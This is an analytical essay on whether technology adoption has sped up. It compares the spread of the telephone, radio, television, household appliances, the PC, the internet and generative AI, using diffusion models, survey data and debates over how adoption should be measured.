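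Hannemyr counted the users of four technologies in the United States again, starting each count when people had largely settled on what the technology was for. For the telephone he chose 1878, when an exchange in New Haven connected 21 subscribers who could call one another. Before that, some people thought the telephone was for relaying concerts, and others thought it was for listening in on the office from home.

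Radio's adoption period starts in 1920, with the first commercial broadcasting station, because before then ships and armies used radio to exchange messages. Television's starts in 1945, when the end of the war let manufacturers make sets to a standard that regulators had approved in 1941. The internet's starts in 1989, when companies began to sell access to the public. Until then, the internet's rules had banned non-scientific use.

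The best historical records count households, so he multiplied the number of households with each technology by the average household size. A family of four with one television therefore counts as four users. This method includes people who never used the device, which he thinks inflates the figures for the telephone and the internet most, because they were harder to use. But it leaves out people who went online only at work or school.

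The table gives his counts, with shares calculated from the American population in each year.

| | Telephone | Radio | Television | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1878 | 1920 | 1945 | 1989 |
| Users after 5 years | 0.6 million | 17 million | 16 million | 6.1 million |
| Share of Americans | 1% | 15% | 11% | 2% |
| Users after 10 years | 0.9 million | 56 million | 80 million | 79 million |
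| Share of Americans | 1.5% | 45% | 48% | 28% |
| Years to 50 million users | about 43 | about 9 | about 8 | about 9 |

Only the telephone spread slowly. The internet had about as many users after ten years as television did, but they were a much smaller share of the population. A fixed target such as 50 million users makes later technologies look faster because the population keeps growing. Fifty million people were about 41% of Americans when radio reached that number, 31% when television did and 18% when the internet did.

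### Moving the start date

By these counts, the number of American users passed 50 million around 1929 for radio, 1953 for television and 1998 for the internet. The adoption times depend heavily on the start dates chosen.

| Product | Years to 50 million from early technical work | Years to 50 million from public service |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 35 (wireless telegraph demonstration, 1894) | 9 (first commercial station, 1920) |
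| Television | 42 (first patent, 1911) | 8 (end of the war, 1945) |
| Internet | 29 (the research network ARPAnet, 1969) | 9 (first commercial providers, 1989) |

The internet spread somewhat faster than radio and television when all three are timed from early technical work, and about as fast when they are timed from the start of public service. The large gap appears only when an old technology is timed from its invention and a new one from its launch, as in the Dallas table's comparison of the telephone and the mobile phone.

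The internet looks as slow as the telephone if adoption is measured from 1969, since it was still a network for researchers ten years later. Measured from 1993, it looks faster than any earlier technology, because by that count it reached 28% of Americans in six years, while radio and television each reached between 14% and 21% in their first six.

Counting from 1993 makes internet adoption look too fast compared with radio and television, because more than six million Americans were already using the internet in 1994, while radio and television had fewer than ten thousand users at their start dates. Counting from 1989 also makes it look slightly too fast, since the internet already had about 400,000 American users then. The internet also gained many users at once in 1994 and 1995, when older online services such as CompuServe and America Online connected their roughly eight million subscribers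 to it.

DiMaggio and Cohen make another reasonable comparison in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*, between household television from 1948 and household internet from 1994. Counted from those years, television took about six years to reach half of American homes and the internet took about seven.

### Studies of many products

Four technologies are too few to establish a trend. In 1992 the marketing researcher Barry Bayus used a large set of home appliances to test the belief that products spread faster than they used to. He fitted an adoption curve to each appliance, calculated several measures of speed, and found no statistical relationship between those measures and the year the product was introduced.

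Most later studies disagree with him. The most useful, Christophe Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), covers 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. Van den Bulte measured the time a product takes to rise from one level of ownership to a higher one, which avoids arguments about when it was invented.

His method uses the standard equation for an S-curve. Let F be the share of eventual owners who already have the product. Each year, the chance that one of the remaining households buys it is q · F, because more owners means more people to copy or hear from. The share of owners then grows at this rate:

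dF/dt = q · F · (1 − F)

If q is 0.48, for example, and half of the eventual owners have the product, the others are buying at a rate of 24% a year. Solving the equation shows that ln(F/(1 − F)) rises by q each year. Between 10% and 90% of eventual owners it rises by ln 81, or about 4.39, so the climb takes:

T = 4.39 / q

The average q was about 0.48, which means that a product took about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual owners. q rose by about 0.09 per decade. The estimated time fell from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980.

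This is good evidence that adoption has sped up, but much more gradually than Kurzweil describes, with adoption times halving in 34 years rather than ten. Individual products also vary widely around the average. Television went from 9% of homes to 56% between 1950 and 1954, which gives a q of about 0.64 if nearly every home was eventually going to have one. That is Van den Bulte's estimated average for products that took off around 1980.

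Almost all of the differences in speed disappeared once he accounted for purchasing power, unemployment, changes in the population, and the kinds of products in the sample, and no trend over time remained.

Adoption is still faster if people buy things sooner because they are richer, though it should stop getting faster if incomes stop rising. But a change in the mix of products can lower the average adoption time even if no particular kind of product spreads faster than it used to. Personal computers and video recorders, which had competing technical standards early on, spread faster than other products after reaching 5% of homes, and such products appear only late in the data.

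### Entertainment and housework

The kind of product affected adoption speed just as much in earlier decades. Bowden and Offer's *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994) found that in the United States and Britain since the 1920s, appliances for entertainment spread faster than those for housework.

Families put entertainment first when they decided which appliances to buy, even though a washing machine saves hours of hard work. One reason is that housework appliances did not shorten the time people spent on housework until television gave them something else to do with their time. Radio and television also improved quickly, got cheaper, and appealed to both men and women, whereas housework appliances were mainly for women.

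A list that has washing machines and vacuum cleaners in its early decades and devices with screens in its later ones will show adoption speeding up even if the speed within each group stayed the same. The fairer test is to compare products that people bought for similar reasons. For radio, television, the video recorder and the internet, the time taken to spread from a tenth of American homes to half did not fall steadily over seventy years.

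### Why the cross-country evidence differs

Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags have shrunk, while radio, television and the internet took similar times to spread among American households. Both can be true, because a lag ends when a country first uses a technology and the household figures mostly describe its spread after that.

Suppose a machine invented in 1900 arrives in some country in 1940 and then takes 14 years to spread through it. Another, invented in 1980, arrives in 1987 and also takes 14 years to spread. The total time from invention to widespread use has fallen from 54 years to 21, although both machines spread equally fast once they arrived. American data can't show much of this change, because many of these products went on sale first in the United States and so arrived there with little delay.

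The evidence is weakest for a third interval, the wait between a working prototype and a product that ordinary people can buy. Television's wait was long partly because of disputes over standards and a world war, and nobody can say how long it would have been otherwise. A trend based on a handful of such cases depends heavily on chance events.

### Generative AI against the PC and the internet

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) tried to measure a new technology in the same way as two older ones. In 1984 the US government's monthly labour survey asked people whether they used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. Bick and colleagues used the same wording to ask about generative AI, software that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.

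Their survey reaches about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter through an online panel. People who join such panels may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the economists checked their results against a Pew survey that recruited people by post and included some without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and the economists found 29% later that year.

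They counted from the first mass-market product for each technology: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. They say they chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The AI figures in the table come from the latest update of the survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The PC and internet figures come from the original paper and from the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024).

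| Share using it | Generative AI | Internet | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | Under 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| About 40% | Under 2 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| About 60% | 3.5 years | 7 years | Between 12 and 20 years |

By May 2026, 62% of working-age adults used generative AI. The internet took twice as long to reach that level.

The original paper found that the difference came from use outside work. At work, 27% of employees used AI after two years and 25% used a computer after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. The economists later raised their estimates for 2024, and the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026).

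If anything, the comparison overstates how quickly the PC was adopted. The 1984 question covered any computer, including the terminals that bank tellers and airline clerks had used since before the IBM PC came out in 1981, so some of the 25% had not adopted anything new since then.

The result is also fairly robust to the choice of start date. Counted from 2020, when OpenAI first opened GPT-3 to outside developers, AI took six years to reach 60%, still slightly less than the internet took from 1995. Counted from 1989, the internet took 13 years, and counting from the Apple II in 1977 lengthens the PC's time as well. A change of start date could reverse the order of radio, television and the internet, but only a very uneven choice of dates would change AI's place.

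Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* reports that 64% of American adults surveyed around the start of 2026 had used AI in the past month, and describes this as about twice as fast as the adoption of television in the 1950s. Early adoption figures support a difference of roughly that size. AI use rose from nothing to 52% of working-age adults in about two and a half years, so the rise from 10% to 50% took less time than that. The same rise took four years for television, but only two for the video recorder.

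AI's later growth has been less remarkable, with use rising from 45% to 62% in the 21 months to May 2026. If everyone will eventually use AI, that gives a q of 0.40 in Van den Bulte's equation, or 11 years to go from 10% to 90%. If only 80% ever will, q is 0.57, or just under eight years. Both rates are slower than his average for products from 1980. AI is ahead because of its first two years, when tens of millions of people tried out a free website.

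### User counts and the new 50-million claims

People now cite ChatGPT's user totals in place of the old claim about the internet. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. This is often compared with 730 days for Twitter and 1,277 for Netflix, but Netflix's first customers had to pay a subscription and wait for discs by post.

Twitter is a fairer comparison because it was also a free website, and ChatGPT gained its first users far faster. But Twitter launched in 2006, when far fewer people were online, and it was of little use to anyone whose friends hadn't joined, while people could use ChatGPT on their own from the first day.

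ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 900 million, about one person in nine worldwide, in February 2026, a little over three years after its release. In 1997, four years after the release of the Mosaic browser, the highest estimates of internet use were a little over 100 million people, or about one in sixty. Population growth explains only a small part of the difference in user numbers. Most of the difference arose because billions of people already had the internet by 2022 and could start using ChatGPT without buying anything.

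### Trying, daily use and reorganized work

Estimates of how many people have adopted AI differ partly because surveys define adoption differently. Until 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether they had ever used a chatbot. Someone who tried one in 2023 and never used it again would count as a user in every later survey that asked this question.

The figures get smaller as the definition gets stricter:

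| Measure of adoption in the United States in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Working-age adults who use generative AI at all | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
| Working-age adults who use it every day | about 15% |
| Work hours in which people use it | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saves, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% |

The weekly figure and the figures for hours come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The daily figure follows from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which reports that nearly 90% of users turn to AI weekly and about a quarter do so daily. Other surveys differ somewhat. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing guide, puts daily chatbot use at 24% of adults. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S.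 workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in which half used AI at work and 13% used it daily.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the stricter measures are the ones that matter. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In a passage quoted in the blogger oliviahelens's reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they object that comparisons with the PC ignore both the hours people spend using AI and the high price of a computer. They write that AI may well have spread much more slowly than the PC once both are included. Narayanan, quoted by irvingwb (2025), says that technology adoption does not seem to be getting faster at all, and that people used AI for only about an hour per working week.

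Their figures came from the first survey in August 2024, when the estimated share of work hours spent using AI was between 0.5% and 3.5%. The survey's current estimates are 4.1% for roughly that time and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. Since mid-2024, the share of hours has grown by about 54% and the number of people using AI at work by about 36%, so the average user is also using it more.

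Whether this is faster than the PC depends on how much of their work time computer users spent on the machines in 1984, and nobody collected that figure. A quarter of workers used a computer that year. If they spent a quarter of their time on it, computers accounted for about 6.3% of work hours, the same as AI today. If they spent half, the PC was well ahead. Secretaries and data-entry clerks were among the main users, and they may have spent most of the day at a keyboard. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hours, even though AI has clearly reached more people.

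The depth of AI use varies a great deal between jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But most workers used it for fewer than 3% of tasks, according to the same economists' summary for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Among computer and information research scientists, 87% used AI, compared with 8% of receptionists.

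The economists call this pattern widespread but shallow. They also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, even compared with others who did similar work. They suggest that learning to use AI takes an initial effort, after which each new use is easier. If so, people should keep using AI for more of their tasks after the number of users levels off.

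People can use a technology every day without reorganizing their work around it. Narayanan, in slides for the World Bank, separates early adoption from the later stage in which people adapt to a technology, and says that adoption happens "at human speed". An office where each employee drafts emails with a chatbot has adopted AI, but its jobs, departments and procedures haven't changed.

No survey here measures reorganization directly. The closest evidence is adoption by firms, which is much lower than adoption by workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Many employees were evidently using it on their own initiative. The figures are not fully comparable, because most firms are small and a large company counts only once. In the Stanford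 figures, executives in most of the seven countries surveyed expected their firms to use generative AI less over the next three years.

### Price and what people already own

Generative AI had a big advantage over the PC and the internet because most people could use it without buying anything. A family that wanted the internet in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and a monthly subscription. The technology analyst Evans points out in *GenAI's adoption puzzle* that ChatGPT's faster uptake is unsurprising, since it is just a website and received constant press coverage. He is puzzled that so few weekly users come back every day if the product is as important as its makers say.

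A low price really does speed up adoption, so it doesn't make the adoption figures wrong, but it does make them weaker evidence of how useful a technology is. A family that spent 210 hours' wages on an IBM PC in 1981 must have expected to get a lot out of it, while someone who opens a free chatbot may only be curious. AI and the PC can therefore have equal adoption rates without being equally useful, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge.

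The historian of technology Lee Vinsel argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he published in November, that the spread of AI has so far been "totally normal". He draws on a long line of research on adoption as a social process. A few enthusiasts show others what a tool can do, and hype encourages people to experiment. Most people adopt the tool only when its usefulness is obvious and its price has come down, and they stop using tools that disappoint them.

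Vinsel's account of how people adopt things fits the survey evidence on learning well, but it is less convincing as a claim about speed. If most people wait until a tool has proved itself, 62% adoption in three and a half years is hard to call normal, unless many of those people are still experimenting. He offers no adoption figures that would settle this. He does consider the tools themselves clearly useful for historical research.

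### Which comparisons still show faster adoption

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* claims that technologies are spreading more quickly over time and that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history. The second claim is much better supported than the first, for which the evidence is a chart of how quickly American households adopted technologies from electricity to the internet.

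| What the comparison measures | Products | Have times fallen? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention to first use in each country | Technologies of the past two centuries | Yes, a great deal |
| A tenth to nine tenths of eventual owners | 31 American household products | Yes, by half in 34 years, but no trend remains after allowing for income, population and product type |
| Start of public service to 50 million Americans | Radio, television and the internet | No |
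| A tenth of American homes to half | Radio, television, the video recorder and the internet | No steady trend |
| Mass-market launch to 60% of working-age adults | Generative AI, the internet and the PC | Yes |
| Mass-market launch to a given share of work hours | Generative AI and the PC | Unknown |

The telephone makes adoption appear to accelerate in almost any list of household technologies, because it comes first and spread extremely slowly. Without it, the American record from the 1920s to the 1990s shows some products spreading quickly and others slowly in nearly every decade.

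Generative AI might be the start of a period in which software spreads in two or three years because people already own the devices it runs on, but one product isn't enough to establish that. The video recorder also spread very fast in the 1980s, and the internet later took longer.
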